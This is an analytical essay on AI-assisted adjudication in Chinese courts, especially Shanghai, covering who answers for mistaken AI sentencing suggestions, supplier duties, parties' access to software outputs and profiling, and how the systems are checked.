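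In February 2025, the Communist Party's Central Committee issued opinions on strengthening trial work, which call on courts to use digital tools in more areas and promote intelligent tools. According to the Supreme People's Court Monitor, SPC president Zhang Jun has described carrying out the document as the courts' main political task for the foreseeable future. The document is not a law that a defendant can rely on in court, but the Party leads China's courts, so court leaders have strong reasons to show progress.

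Zhang emphasized caution more in his March 2026 report to the national legislature. According to Caixin, he said that courts should develop AI for trials steadily and prudently, that it must keep an "assistive" role, and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility. Caixin called this a red line in its headline. Most of this repeats the auxiliary principle of 2022, and a work report does not create a new duty for a judge in Shanghai. But the report shows that the SPC still limited AI to an assistive role after language models had become much more capable.

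By November 2026 the SPC was drafting more specific rules, the *Opinions on Regulating AI-Assisted Adjudication*. *法官主导、技术辅助、提质增效* (Supreme People's Court, 2026), published on 20 November, describes two consultation meetings. The SPC had also built its own AI application, using a language model that it trained on laws, judicial interpretations and a large number of cases. Some intermediate and basic courts were testing the application within the national case-handling system. *听取各方面意见 规范人工智能辅助审判工作* (Legal Daily, 2026) reports that the SPC wanted the new rules to fill gaps before the testing went further.

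The participants included legislators, lawyers, officials and academics, among them Zhang Linghan, who has warned that automation narrows judges' discretion. According to the SPC, they agreed that judges must lead, with technology assisting them, and that courts must put the quality of judgments first and never pursue efficiency alone. The second point would have practical consequences for Shanghai, where one of the court's tenders sets a target for saving time but none for the accuracy of suggested sentences.

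Several suggestions from the meetings address weaknesses in the 2022 opinions. One participant proposed ethical tests before a system starts, monitoring while it runs and an objective evaluation afterwards. Another wanted the rules to distinguish generative AI from systems that analyse large amounts of data, and to state which of them the rules cover. That would help settle which of Shanghai's warning models are covered. A third asked for a separate chapter listing the red lines and forbidden uses. Another request was to consult more front-line judges, since they would know best which alerts they ignore.

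These were comments on a draft, and the SPC was free to reject them. The participants also agreed that the tools should run inside the national case-handling system. If the SPC requires this, Shanghai may have to move its own tools into that system or connect them to it. A single national system would be easier to inspect, but a mistake in it would affect courts across the country.

The SPC's September 2026 opinions on AI disputes cover lawsuits over matters such as cloned voices, training data and self-driving cars, according to the National Law Review's summary.

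### Do judges have to consult AI?

In 2022 the South China Morning Post reported that AI had a role in every verdict in China. Chen, in *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system*, attributed this to the SPC and cited an article by Xu Jianfeng, the head of its information centre. But Chen quotes Xu making a narrower claim, that the system "now connects to the desk of every working judge". Judges with access to a system may not use it, and Jia has admitted that some expensive court systems went almost unused.

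Xu's team also credited AI with cutting the average judge's workload by more than a third. They were responsible for the system, so they had an interest in showing that it was everywhere and worked well. Their article is reasonable evidence that courts had installed the technology widely, but it doesn't show that AI influenced each judgment.

The national rules do not support the related claim that judges must consult AI in every case and explain in writing whenever they reject its advice. In 2022 the SPC required judges to search for similar cases only in the four situations, and they could do so with ordinary keywords. Since December 2022, the SPC's opinions have expressly allowed judges to decline AI assistance.

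The claim may come from confusing past cases with software. A judge must write a report after a compulsory search for past cases, and must explain in her judgment whether she referred to a guiding case that a party cited. Both duties concern what other courts decided. If the software suggests a sentence of 18 months and she imposes 14, neither duty requires her to mention the suggestion.

The claim is closer to the truth now than it was in 2022. If Article 19 of the database rules applies to every case, each judge has to use a digital search, and Shanghai's phase-two search relies on a language model. A judge could also receive a deviation warning and have to answer it, or explain herself to a division head who has seen it. Local court leaders can create such a duty through their software settings, without the SPC writing it into a national rule.

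## Who answers for a wrong judgment that followed an AI suggestion?

The same rules on responsibility apply to a Chinese judge who follows a bad suggestion from software as to one who misreads the file unaided. The SPC wrote those rules with human mistakes in mind. They make it fairly clear who is responsible for a judgment, but they are hard to apply to a mistake that began in a search setting or a language model.

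### When does a judge answer for a mistake?

The main document is *最高人民法院关于完善人民法院司法责任制的若干意见* (2015), the SPC's opinions on the judicial responsibility system. Under it, a judge answers for the quality of her cases for life, but she is liable for unlawful adjudication only if she deliberately broke the law or if her gross negligence led to a wrong judgment with serious consequences. A careless mistake that an appeal court corrects in time would not normally make her liable.

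The SPC did not define gross negligence or serious consequences in the opinions. Zhou Changjun, a law professor at Shandong University, complained in *司法责任制改革中的法官问责* (2016) that the standard for holding judges to account was unclear. AI makes this problem worse because the opinions give no guidance on how much of a program's output a careful judge should check.

When a retrial changes a judgment, the opinions exempt the judge if she read the law or weighed disputed facts differently from the later court, provided she can reasonably explain her view. She is also exempt if new evidence appeared, the law or policy changed, a party gave up a claim or caused the factual error, or a legal document on which the judgment relied was revoked or changed. Mistaken software output does not fit that last exemption, since it is only a reference and not a legal document. A final, general exemption covers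 judges who performed their duties lawfully and should not be responsible, and a judge misled by the court's own software would probably have to rely on it.

Responsibility also depends on who made the decision:

| How the court decided | Who answers |
|---|---|
| One judge sat alone | That judge, for all the facts and law |
| A panel decided | The panel members jointly, with shares that reflect their conduct, opinions and fault |
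| The adjudication committee overruled the panel | The committee members in the majority |
| The adjudication committee upheld the panel | The panel and the committee members in the majority |
| The panel deliberately hid key evidence from the committee | The panel members, and the committee members partly or not at all |

A judge who worries about a deviation warning has a reason to want the committee involved, because she does not answer for the result if it overrules her panel and gets the case wrong.

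### Who investigates and punishes?

The 2015 opinions originally covered only courts in pilot reforms. Under the SPC's 2021 trial rules on disciplining judges, *法官惩戒工作程序规定（试行）*, courts nationwide use the opinions to decide whether a judge breached her duties.

The judge's own court receives the complaint and investigates with its president's approval. If people disagree about whether the judgment was wrong, the court's trial supervision department or adjudication committee gives an opinion. For a judge in a Shanghai district court, the case then goes to the Shanghai High People's Court, which can bring it before the city's judicial discipline committee. Judges hold at least half the seats on such a committee, and the rest go to people such as legislators, legal scholars, prosecutors and lawyers.

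The committee holds a hearing where the judge can present evidence and defend herself. It then decides whether she acted deliberately, was grossly negligent, was ordinarily negligent or did nothing wrong. At least two thirds of all its members must agree. The court, not the committee, chooses the penalty, which can range from a delayed promotion to removal from office. The judge can ask for a review and then appeal to the court above.

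This procedure is awkward in AI cases because the Shanghai High People's Court commissioned the software and set the cut-off for similar cases, and its staff also handle the committee's daily work. A judge who says the software misled her is therefore partly accusing the court that brings the case against her. The 2021 rules require committee members with a personal interest to step aside, but contain no similar rule for a court that designed the system. They also don't reserve a committee seat for anyone who understands software, although the judge can ask the committee to call witnesses. An independent technical report would help in such cases.

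After a finding of ordinary negligence, the court can still criticise or formally admonish the judge for a minor breach. Ding Lianghua, a law professor at Central South University, argues in *法官责任的层次及展开* (2024) that judges remain answerable for other unlawful conduct in their cases, even though the discipline procedure covers only deliberate breaches and gross negligence with serious consequences.

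### Following a bad suggestion

Suppose the software misses that a defendant surrendered. It suggests 22 months instead of 18, and a judge sitting alone imposes 22. The 2015 opinions give her full responsibility for the facts and the law, and under the auxiliary principle she cannot pass responsibility for the mistake on to the software.

It is much less clear that she was grossly negligent. If the indictment mentioned the surrender, the case against her is fairly strong, because she had to read the indictment anyway. The high court also ordered a calculator that immediately shows the judge how adding or removing factors such as surrender changes the sentence. With that on her screen, she would find it harder to claim that she could not have noticed. But if the surrender appeared in one line of a long police record, a committee might well find only ordinary negligence. It would also have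 to decide whether four extra months in prison are a serious consequence. They are for the defendant, but the opinions don't make clear whether that is serious enough for discipline.

Software that drafts judgments creates a similar problem. One ground for discipline is gross negligence that causes a serious error in the operative part of a judgment, which states the sentence or order. When a judge's assistant drafts the text, the assistant is responsible for their share of the work and the judge is responsible for checking it. Software cannot be held responsible, so the judge would answer for the whole draft.

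### Departing from a sound suggestion

Suppose the software correctly suggests 18 months, but the judge imposes 26 because she wrongly treats the defendant as a repeat offender. She has no duty to follow the suggestion, so departing from it is not a breach. If the law on repeat offending is open to argument and she can explain her reading of it, she is exempt. If she misread his record, the committee has to decide how serious that mistake was.

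The rules don't settle how much a correct AI suggestion should count as evidence against a judge who rejected it. An investigator who faulted her because the right answer was on her screen would be judging in hindsight unless he also knew how often the software was wrong. If one suggestion in four had been wrong that year, she would have had good reason to trust her own view.

For judges, as for prosecutors, departing from the software may also be riskier than following it. Shuai proposes that judges should be free to keep their own view after an alert without suffering for it, at least until the court starts a procedure to reopen the case. This would protect most judges who depart from the usual outcome, but not those whose cases the court reopens, who are the most likely to need protection.

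### Missing a decisive guiding case

Suppose a guiding case would have decided a dispute, but the software scored it 69 and left it off the list shown to the judge. If the judge had a duty to search, she was responsible for the accuracy of the search, and relying on the automatic list alone probably breached that duty. If one of the parties cited the case, she had to respond to it, and its absence from the list does not excuse a failure to do so.

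Responsibility is difficult to assign if nobody cited the guiding case and the judge's duty to search was unclear. The exemption for different readings of the law fits badly because she never read the case. Yet gross negligence seems too harsh a description of a judge who used the court's own tool and found nothing. The losing party can appeal on the ground that she misapplied the law, but a successful appeal would correct only the judgment. The tool's cut-off would stay at 70, so the next judge might not see the same case either.

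Court leaders might not catch the mistake either. If they use the same software to look for conflicts with similar judgments, they will miss the same guiding case.

### Dismissing a correct warning

A dismissed warning leaves much better evidence, because digital systems record what judges do. Fan Chuanming, who teaches law at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, describes this recording in *被敞视的法官* (2025). If a judge left out a compulsory fine, marked a warning model's alert about it as unhelpful and signed the judgment, an investigator could show that she had received the warning.

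The requirement of serious consequences applies to gross negligence but not to deliberate breaches. A forgotten fine might not be serious enough for discipline, but if the system had alerted the judge, the omission could look deliberate. The investigator would still have to show that she understood the alert and chose to break the law. If she received 40 alerts that week and 35 were false alarms, she may have closed this one out of habit, which is careless but not deliberate.

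A judge who dismisses a warning about discretion, however, may be right, so dismissing it should not count as a breach. Shuai describes a system that alerts the judge when her decision clearly differs from 85 per cent of similar judgments by her own court and the courts above it. If she keeps her decision, the system sends it to her division head for discussion. The division head then has responsibilities of his own.

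### Who else could answer?

A court president or division head can be held responsible for a wrong judgment that has serious consequences if he neglected or misused his supervisory powers, either deliberately or through gross negligence. This might apply to a division head who saw a correct warning about a missing fine and ignored it. His case would be handled under the rules for managing officials, so it would not necessarily go before the discipline committee, which includes outside members.

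He also may not change the decision himself, though he can send a case that worries him to a judges' meeting or the adjudication committee. Xinhua's *Top court moves to further enforce judicial accountability* (2018) reports that the SPC barred court leaders from giving instructions in cases they did not personally hear. However, Finder and Papagianneas's *Guidance on the Special Handling of Four Types of Cases* explains that SPC guidance issued in 2021 requires leaders to be involved in politically or socially sensitive cases. If a leader goes beyond his powers and presses a judge to follow a deviation warning, the judge should record it. A judge who fails to record interference by an official, or to resist it when she should, can be liable for the wrong judgment that results.

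A prosecutor answers under the procuratorate's own rules, because the 2015 opinions cover only court personnel. She could be at fault if she left the victim's forgiveness out of the data and then recommended the inflated sentence the software produced. The judge would still have to check the recommendation before accepting it.

Responsibility is hardest to assign to the court office that sets thresholds. The 2015 opinions cover judges and court leaders, and apply by analogy to staff such as assistants, clerks and bailiffs. They don't mention the people who configure software. Setting a threshold is arguably part of managing trials, since it determines what every judge sees. On this view, an official who set it at 70 without testing it, and then ignored complaints that it hid guiding cases, could be grossly negligent. But an investigator would have to connect the setting to a particular wrong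 judgment, and the judge's own failure to search would be an easier explanation.

This is probably the biggest gap in the rules. A judge's carelessness affects her own cases, while a bad setting can affect thousands.

### What do the supplier and the model provider owe?

The supplier of Shanghai's case-assistance system will owe its duties to the court, not to the parties. The high court's terms require the supplier to maintain the software for free for one year after acceptance and the hardware for three. If a software fault stops the system, the supplier has one working day to restore it. The court can refuse a product with obvious defects or make the supplier rebuild it at its own expense. The supplier remains fully responsible under the contract even if the court accepts the work or chooses not to attend the tests.

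Under the security terms, the supplier's staff may not copy, store or pass on any data from the system without permission, or handle it on devices the court has not approved.

These terms deal well with a system that crashes or leaks. They are much less useful when the software works normally but gives bad advice, because they do not mention wrong judgments or compensation for people harmed by them. The court could argue that software which regularly misses surrenders has an obvious defect, but one missed surrender would be weak evidence of that, especially as the terms set no acceptable error rate. The supplier could also blame the rules for extracting the facts, which the high court's plan requires judges to provide.

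Zheng Xi, a law professor at Beijing Foreign Studies University, would add technical standards. In *科技企业参与人工智能司法应用及其规制* (2025), he proposes that these include a realistic tolerance for errors, and that a company whose software stays within it should be able to use that as a defence. This is reasonable for the company, since no software is perfect, but it would leave the judge in a worse position. If a standard allowed errors in 2 per cent of cases, a supplier whose software made errors in 200 cases out of 10,000 would have a defence, while the judges could face an inquiry over any of the 200.

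The provider of Faxin, the underlying language model, is one step further from the judgment than the supplier. If an update to Faxin pushed a guiding case below the cut-off, the case would disappear from the list even though neither the supplier nor the court had changed anything. To prove this, an investigator would need to know which version of Faxin was running when the list was produced and be able to rerun it.

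Chinese scholars have debated how a future AI law should divide liability. *人工智能应用责任的主体识别与归责设计* argues against making developers the first to pay and would treat providers and users differently for products and services. For high-risk AI, it proposes liability without fault so that victims get compensation. The article concerns AI in general, and lawmakers would have to decide whether its proposals should apply to a court that uses AI to help make a judgment.

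### Can the injured party get money from the state?

The State Compensation Law provides a remedy in the most serious criminal cases. If someone serves a prison sentence and a retrial then acquits them, the state owes them compensation, and they do not have to prove that the judge or the software was at fault. This suits cases in which the court used AI, because the person may have no way to find out what the software suggested.

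The law provides much less compensation for someone who was guilty but received too long a sentence. The man who served 22 months instead of 18 would generally get nothing. A party who loses a civil case because of a wrong judgment also normally has to rely on an appeal or retrial. In civil cases, the state pays mainly for wrongful court measures, such as unlawfully freezing property, and for mistakes in enforcement.

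After paying compensation, the state can recover money from officials who took bribes or bent the law in the case. A judge who honestly relied on bad software would not be one of them. To recover anything from the supplier, the court would need a claim under their contract.

### Has anyone answered for such a mistake?

Neither Zheng's article nor Wu and Lin's summary of their research describes a Chinese disciplinary decision, retrial or compensation claim in which court AI was the central issue. Zheng takes his examples of judges who consulted ChatGPT from Colombia and India, and his example of serious unfairness from an American risk-scoring program. Such cases may still exist in China.

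Such a case could easily escape notice. Under the 2021 rules, a disciplinary decision goes to the judge, her personnel file and the discipline committee, and the rules do not require the court to publish it. A retrial court can decide whether the judgment was wrong without asking why the judge made the mistake. A compensation claim after an acquittal depends on the acquittal. In all three proceedings, the documents might not mention software that contributed to the mistake.

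A lack of reported cases is therefore poor evidence that the systems are safe. Courts are not necessarily hiding failures, since judges may catch most bad suggestions and appeals may correct others before anyone considers discipline. To find out more, the courts could record whether the original judge saw a suggestion on the point, and whether she followed it, whenever an appeal or retrial changes a judgment.

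### Should the judge answer alone?

The SPC's 2022 opinions on AI place final responsibility on the person who decides the case, and Shenzhen's courts take the same position. 第一财经's *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026) quotes Liu Zhuang, a law professor at the University of Hong Kong who has followed Shenzhen's language-model system since its early stages. He expects judges to give AI more and more tasks, but thinks a human must always bear final responsibility, even if AI one day understands complex evidence.

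The advantage of this rule is that everyone knows in advance who has to check the work. If judges could share the blame with a program, some would check less. The rule also works fairly well with Shenzhen's method, as Liu describes it, because the judge reaches a preliminary decision before the model drafts reasons for it, and she then revises the draft. Liu worries that well-written reasons could entrench a mistake the judge has already made, though he says there is not yet enough evidence for this.

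The rule is harder to defend when judges see the AI's suggestion before making up their own minds. Shanghai's planned sentencing tool runs automatically once the hearing has opened, so a judge may see a suggested sentence before she has chosen her own. Zheng also wants judges to answer for wrong judgments, provided that courts protect them from the influence of the technology and the companies behind it. Otherwise, he argues, it makes little sense to hold only the judge responsible, and everyone involved will try to shift the blame. In *司法人工智能：风险、定位与法律规制*, a study of the 206 System, Liu Zifan (2022) similarly combines the judge's responsibility with limits on where courts may use AI.

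Another position is that developers and court managers should share responsibility with the judge. Zheng supports this in part, since he wants companies to answer for misconduct and for negligence that leads to data leaks. Ma Changshan, in *司法人工智能的重塑效应及其限度*, calls for separate rules and remedies for algorithmic decisions. The best reason for sharing responsibility is that the judge cannot see or change many of the choices that shape a suggestion. Lim and Akdemir write that courts in the United States, Britain and Australia test reliability case by case, through challenges from the parties and later sanctions, while Chinese courts rely on central oversight of the whole system. If central officials are supposed to make the system reliable, it is reasonable to hold them responsible when they fail.

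Sharing responsibility would also make inquiries longer, and a judge with a weak defence could bring the supplier and the technical office into every case. The rules could avoid much of this by making each party responsible for a separate task. The judge would answer for her decision and the office for its settings, and neither could use the other's mistake as an excuse.

Wu and Lin are more pessimistic, based on their fieldwork. They found that the system's complexity gives officials an excuse when a sentence turns out to be wrong. People can blame the algorithm, its developer, or the prosecutor or judge who relied on it, and Wu and Lin see this as a serious challenge to China's accountability reforms. They do not say in their summary how often this happens.

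This doesn't contradict the SPC's position, because a rule can make the judge responsible even if investigators find it too hard to prove her fault. The reforms also had problems unrelated to AI. In *关于进一步全面落实司法责任制的实施意见* (2018), the SPC acknowledged that some places had not fully carried them out. Ding writes that courts were fairly thorough in letting the judges who hear a case decide it, but had more difficulty holding them responsible for their decisions. The Party's Central Political and Legal Affairs Commission held a special meeting on the problem in 2021. On balance, the SPC is right that the judge must answer for her decision, but holding only her responsible would leave nobody clearly responsible for a bad setting.

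### Are technology companies gaining judicial power?

Chen quotes a Chinese law professor who warns of "the erosion of judicial power by technology companies and capital". Zheng explains how this could happen without any company deciding a case. Companies handle the courts' data, and their tools help schedule and sort cases. The tools also influence judgments by recommending cases and assessing evidence. One company, Huayu, has built more than 5,000 high-tech courtrooms and processes over 20,000 hours of hearing recordings a day. iFlytek, which helped build the 206 System, earned 728 million yuan in 2023 from its business with courts, prosecutors and police.

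Those figures show how much courts depend on a few companies, but they aren't evidence that any company has tried to influence a judgment. Zheng argues more convincingly that courts often lack the knowledge to supervise their suppliers, who can also refuse to explain their products by claiming trade secrecy. Some judges told him they avoided using their systems because the systems were so poor. That they could do so suggests the companies don't have much power over the courts.

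The reply is that the courts own and direct the systems. In Shenzhen, according to 第一财经, the court funded the project and assigned 11 judges to it full-time. Rather like product managers, they made sure the functions met judges' needs. In Shanghai too, judges write many of the rules behind the newer tools.

The courts have good control over what the software is for, but less over how it works. Shenzhen's 11 judges could decide that the system should draft reasons only after a judge had reached a decision. But they could not tell from the drafts alone why the underlying Chinese language model, which the project adapted for legal work, produced one argument rather than another.

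Zheng would keep the companies out of some decisions entirely, such as whether a defendant is guilty. He would also bar judges from contacting a company's engineers directly about technical problems in a pending case; such requests would go through the court's technical staff. To prevent dependence on one supplier, he wants competition and a way to remove companies that perform badly. Removing a company may be difficult in Shanghai once its product contains thousands of rules and corrections, unless the court makes sure from the start that it can transfer them to another supplier.

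## Can the parties learn of a suggestion and contest it?

Defendants in Shanghai usually have little chance of learning what the software suggested in their cases. Wu and Lin report that defence lawyers have no access to the 206 System, cannot challenge its algorithms, and often do not know that officials are using it. A party can appeal against a wrong judgment without knowing why the judge got it wrong, but if the mistake began with software, knowing what it suggested helps a great deal.

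### What does a defendant find out?

Suppose police arrest a man for assaulting an officer. Once the case reaches the prosecutors for a decision on charges, the Criminal Procedure Law lets his lawyer read and copy the case file, which contains the evidence and the procedural documents. The law does not mention software, so it is open to argument whether a software prompt telling the police that evidence was missing belongs in the file.

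If a defendant is considering a guilty plea, the prosecutor may show him the predicted sentence. This could be the only output he sees. His lawyer should ask which facts the prosecutor entered and whether the prediction assumes a guilty plea, though Wu and Lin do not mention any duty to answer these questions. The defendant can still object to the recommended sentence, and the court need not accept one that is clearly inappropriate.

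At trial, the phase-two software would give the judge more than a number, because the high court's case-assistance tender requires a tool that sorts what each side has said at each stage and tracks the defendant's attitude to his guilt. The tool records when he admitted the offence, how fully, whether he compensated the victim, and whether he later took anything back. Suppose he told the police that he hit an officer, but tells the court that he did so only after the officer hit him. The software might label this a retraction or a partial admission, which could influence his sentence. The judge can correct the label, but the tender includes no step at which the defendant or his lawyer sees it.

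The defendant's lawyer would probably want to see the sentencing calculator's analysis of possible innocence more than any other output, but the tender doesn't give her access to it either.

The SPC's rules on AI do not require the judgment to mention the software or what it suggested. The defendant has ten days to appeal and does not have to give reasons, and the appeal court reviews the whole case. He can argue that the judge overlooked his surrender even if he does not know that the software overlooked it first.

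A defendant would find it much harder to appeal because of the software itself. The appeal court must order a new trial if the first court restricted a party's statutory procedural rights in a way that may have made the trial unfair. The defendant's lawyer could argue that hiding the software's suggestion did this, but the argument would probably fail unless the sentence was also wrong, because no statute clearly gives the defendant a right to learn of the suggestion.

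### What does a civil litigant find out?

Suppose a woman sues her employer for unpaid wages and has already sued two earlier employers. One of the warning models in the tender flags workers who repeatedly sue several employers, presumably to find people who make a business of such claims. She may have a good explanation, for example that the same person owned both companies, but she will not think to give it unless she knows about the alert.

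She has a better chance of seeing and contesting the list of disputed issues. The high court wants the software's list to appear on the courtroom display as well as in the judge's system, and the hearing outline may appear on the display too. If the list leaves out her overtime claim, she can object at once. This is probably the design's best opportunity for a party to correct an AI output, even if she does not realise that software wrote it.

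Another tool starts automatically during hearings and scans the live transcript for signs that someone wants to settle. If her lawyer says they could discuss the amount, the judge gets a pop-up with suggested wording for proposing mediation. This could help the parties reach an agreement, but the pop-up might also make a careless remark seem more important than it did in the room, and her lawyer would not know to clarify it.

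If she loses, she has 15 days to appeal, and the appeal court reviews the facts and law relevant to what she asks for. More software would then extract her objections to the first judgment, assess whether her new evidence is strong enough to undermine the original findings, and predict how the appeal court might apply the law differently. This analysis starts once the court registers the appeal, so the judge could read a prediction of the outcome before hearing from her. The tender does not provide for her to read or reply to it.

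### Can parties submit their own cases?

The search rules give parties one way to influence which past cases the judge considers. They can submit cases themselves, and the SPC's 2020 opinions and 2024 database rules determine how the court must respond:

| What the party cites | What the court must do |
|---|---|
| A guiding case | State in the judgment whether it referred to the case, and why |
| A reference case from the People's Court Case Database | Respond in the reasons for its judgment |
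| Any other similar judgment | It may respond, for example by explaining its view to the party |

This right is valuable because it requires the judge to address a reference case even if the software did not show it. The public can search the database, so a lawyer can find the case without the court's software. But a party who relies on five ordinary Shanghai judgments may get no written answer, even if those judgments are closer to her case than anything in the database.

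The court's answer also doesn't reveal what the software showed the judge. Suppose the software recommended cases A, B and C, and the losing party cited D. The judge must explain why she did not follow D, but she can leave out A, B and C even if A persuaded her. The losing party might have had a good argument that A was different, but never got to make it.

When a judge has to search for similar cases, her written report would contain answers to some of these questions. However, the report probably belongs in the supplementary volume of the case file, which Chinese courts use for internal documents. The parties' lawyers can consult only the main volume.

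### What would the judge see about the parties?

Under the case-assistance tender, the judge would also see a good deal of information about the parties. Shanghai's system would connect to the SPC's national party profiles, which cover a person's court cases across the country, relationships, addresses, behaviour, credit and petitions (complaints to the authorities outside the ordinary appeal process). A second screen would add contact details, accounts and property, along with household, family and residence-permit data from the city's data centre.

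The judge can also request records of disability, family ties and social-insurance payments, which the software collects once someone approves her request. Petition warnings need no approval. When she opens a party's information, the software searches the petition records of all Shanghai's courts, and a language model summarises what it finds. The system then labels the party's petition risk and sends her a warning.

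Some of this would help the parties. An old address may explain why a defendant never replied, and a disability record could prompt the judge to check whether someone needs a representative. The petition label is much harder to justify because it has no bearing on who is right. A judge might favour a party who seems likely to complain, or dismiss him as a troublemaker. The label would also single people out for using a channel that, as Jia acknowledges, has exposed the courts' mistakes.

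The tender also includes a link that would send information from the court to the city's drug-control platform, known as 626. The platform supplies lists of people and companies that it associates with drugs. The court's software would match these lists against the parties in its cases, including civil disputes, and regularly send the platform details of the cases and the parties. If someone on a list sued over a broken lease, the software could report the dispute to the platform.

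China's Personal Information Protection Law (2021), which applies to courts as state bodies, gives people a right to see and copy their personal information and to have mistakes corrected. But a state body need not tell people that it is using their information, or let them see it, if another law requires secrecy or if telling them would obstruct its work. The right to correction doesn't have these exceptions, but it is hard for a party to use without having seen the profile.

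Even if a party could see the system's output about him, the law would help him more with factual errors, such as a wrong address, than with a label like "high petition risk", which is an opinion and harder to disprove. The law also lets people demand an explanation of important automated decisions and refuse those made by automated means alone. But because judges must make the decisions themselves, a court would probably reply that the software only assisted the judge, and the party would then get no explanation.

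The ordinary rules of evidence may protect him better. A court cannot base its findings on evidence that the parties had no chance to examine. If a judgment relied on his social-insurance record, which nobody had produced in court, he would have a strong ground of appeal. The rule is much less useful if the profile only made the judge doubt his honesty and she did not mention it.

The tender contains no function that would let parties view or correct their profiles. But it does require software that lets them check online which mediation organisation was chosen by random draw and keeps a tamper-resistant record of the whole draw. The high court can therefore choose to commission software whose results the parties can check.

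### Do trade secrets justify keeping the software closed?

Wu and Lin write that technology companies' trade secrecy claims help keep the algorithms closed. Under Chinese law, a trade secret is commercial information that is not publicly known, has commercial value, and is subject to protective steps taken by its owner. A company's source code could easily qualify, as could the parameters a model learned in training.

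Much of the information a defendant needs to contest a suggested sentence comes from his own case file or from the courts. If the software suggests 22 months because it missed that he turned himself in, his lawyer needs the list of facts it used, and those facts came from his file. The similar cases come from the courts, and even many of the software's rules come from judges.

Other challenges concern the code or the model itself, such as a claim that the software consistently suggests longer sentences for unemployed defendants. A court could let an independent expert test the model and require the expert to keep the company's secrets, much as courts handle secret technical evidence in disputes between companies. Trade secrecy is therefore a reason to limit who sees the code, but it does not justify withholding the output from the person it concerns.

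### What must litigants disclose about their own AI?

Courts have started to demand more openness from the parties. In 2025 the Xiamen Maritime Court, which hears shipping disputes in south-eastern China, ruled that lawyers must fully disclose their use of AI, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice. The court then issued trial guidelines on how participants in its cases may use AI.

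A national version followed on 7 September 2026, when the Supreme People's Court issued guidelines on AI disputes, according to The Star's *China's top court posts guidelines on deepfakes, AI disputes* (2026). These appear to be the opinions described in IAPP's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*. Parties who use AI to prepare court filings or case-research reports must make a disclosure and verify that the laws, judicial interpretations and cases they cite are genuine and accurate.

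These duties are reasonable, because language models sometimes invent cases and a judge should not have to discover this herself. The same reasoning applies, if anything more strongly, to a judge who uses a language model, because the other side can check a lawyer's filing but nobody outside the court can check a list only the judge has seen.

Neither the Oxford Institute nor Wu and Lin describe a Chinese court that has accepted a matching duty to tell the parties what its software suggested. A local court may have done so without attracting attention. The SPC's transparency principle comes closest to such a duty, but a party would not learn from a notice about what a product can do what it did in her case.

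### Would notice, access or disclosure help?

Notifying the parties would be the easiest remedy, since a court could add a sentence to the documents it already sends. But if Shanghai uses the 206 System in all criminal cases, as planned, the parties would learn very little from a general statement that "this court uses AI". For the notice to be useful, the court would have to name the tools and state what each produced.

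Wu and Lin propose giving the defence access to the tools too. In the simplest form, the defence lawyer would see what the prosecutor saw. In a more ambitious form, she could enter the facts herself and see, for example, how much the prediction changed when she added the victim's forgiveness. The court would need a restricted version of the system for this, because the system holds information about other people.

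Commercial software is only a partial substitute. The Oxford Institute describes Fa Xiaotao, a program that finds similar cases for lawyers and calculates how often each side won. It can help a lawyer prepare, but it does not show what the 206 System gave the prosecutor. Nor does it solve the problem of unequal access to technology in China's courts, which Wen Xiang, a law professor in Copenhagen, raised in Beijing Review. Defendants still depend on what their lawyers can afford, while public funds pay for prosecutors' tools.

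Disclosing the recommended cases is the most practical remedy. The push function already produces a list of them, which the court could give both sides before the hearing. Each side could then explain why a listed case differs from theirs or add one that is missing. This would also help the judge, because a party with money at stake has a strong reason to look for bad matches.

The main objection to disclosure is that it would expose how judges reach their decisions. Chinese judges must keep the secrets of their trial work, and the parties may not see the records of a panel's deliberations. There is good reason for this, since judges speak more freely if the loser cannot find out who voted against him. But a list that software produces before the judges discuss the case reveals nothing about their views. A record of which cases a judge opened, or how she replied to a warning, reveals much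 more, and the court could keep that confidential.

Suggested sentences are harder to disclose. A defendant who learned after the judgment that the software had suggested 18 months would have a reason to appeal any longer sentence, and judges might follow the software to avoid appeals. Disclosure could then strengthen the anchoring that Wu and Lin found among prosecutors. The court could reduce this risk by showing both sides the facts and adjustments behind the calculation during the hearing, but not the final figure. Either side could then point out that the calculation had left out a surrender, for example, while the judge still had time to correct it.

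## Who checks the systems themselves, and do the checks work?

Because the parties rarely see what the software produced, most of the checking falls to the judge who uses it and the court that ordered it. Shanghai's plans give the judge many ways to check a single output, but give the court much weaker ways to find out how often the software is wrong. The supervision tender requires the system to respond within five seconds and serve at least 100 users at once, but neither that tender nor the case-assistance tender sets an accuracy target.

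### Links to the file

The high court wants the software to link its conclusions to the documents behind them. Suppose a tenant sues for the return of her deposit, and the software concludes that she paid 10,000 yuan and links to the receipt. If it misread a scanned 1,000 as 10,000, the judge would see the mistake on opening the receipt. This is probably the best check in the design, because the original document does not depend on the model.

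Links are less useful when the software has overlooked something. If it misses a later message showing that the landlord already returned half the deposit, the link still leads to a real receipt. The court also ordered a function that displays contradictory evidence side by side, but this helps only if the software found the message.

The software's colour coding may also affect what the judge checks. For each type of dispute, the case-assistance tender includes a map of the points to review. The software marks each point it has reviewed as passed, needing attention or not applicable, and shows unreviewed points in red. A busy judge will naturally start with the warnings. If the software passes 34 of 40 points, two of them wrongly, a judge who opens only the other six will miss both mistakes.

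One default setting could make this worse. When staff choose the document that the software needs for a point, they must also choose what happens if it is missing. The default is "not applicable", which the map counts as reviewed. If a lease is missing, a point that nobody could check could therefore look irrelevant. Staff can change the setting, but a separate "could not check" label would be safer.

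### Corrections and error reports

The judge can correct most of what the software extracts. If she edits the list of disputed issues by hand and a party then changes its claim, the software does not update her list until she asks for a new one. This keeps her edits from being overwritten, but she may go into the hearing with an outdated list.

The supplier also has to collect judges' corrections, including hers, and use them to improve the prompts, the written instructions that the language model follows. One tool, which drafts rulings in employment disputes, also records how often judges adopt its drafts. A high adoption rate could mean that the drafts are good or that judges don't read them closely.

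A correction can spread further than the judge intended. The tool that drafts criminal judgments is meant to record the changes judges make to a defendant's sentence. In the tender's example, a judge takes one month off a drunk-driving sentence, and the software should then keep to the same scale in similar cases. It is unclear whether this applies only to her own cases. If she reduced the sentence because the defendant was driving a sick child to hospital, the reduction should not carry over to other defendants.

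The judge can report mistakes she can't fix herself by clicking a thumbs-down button. She chooses a category, such as an inaccurate conclusion, reasoning she can't trace, or an irrelevant statute or case. She can also add a comment and a screenshot, and a tool lets her blur names. Staff then review the report.

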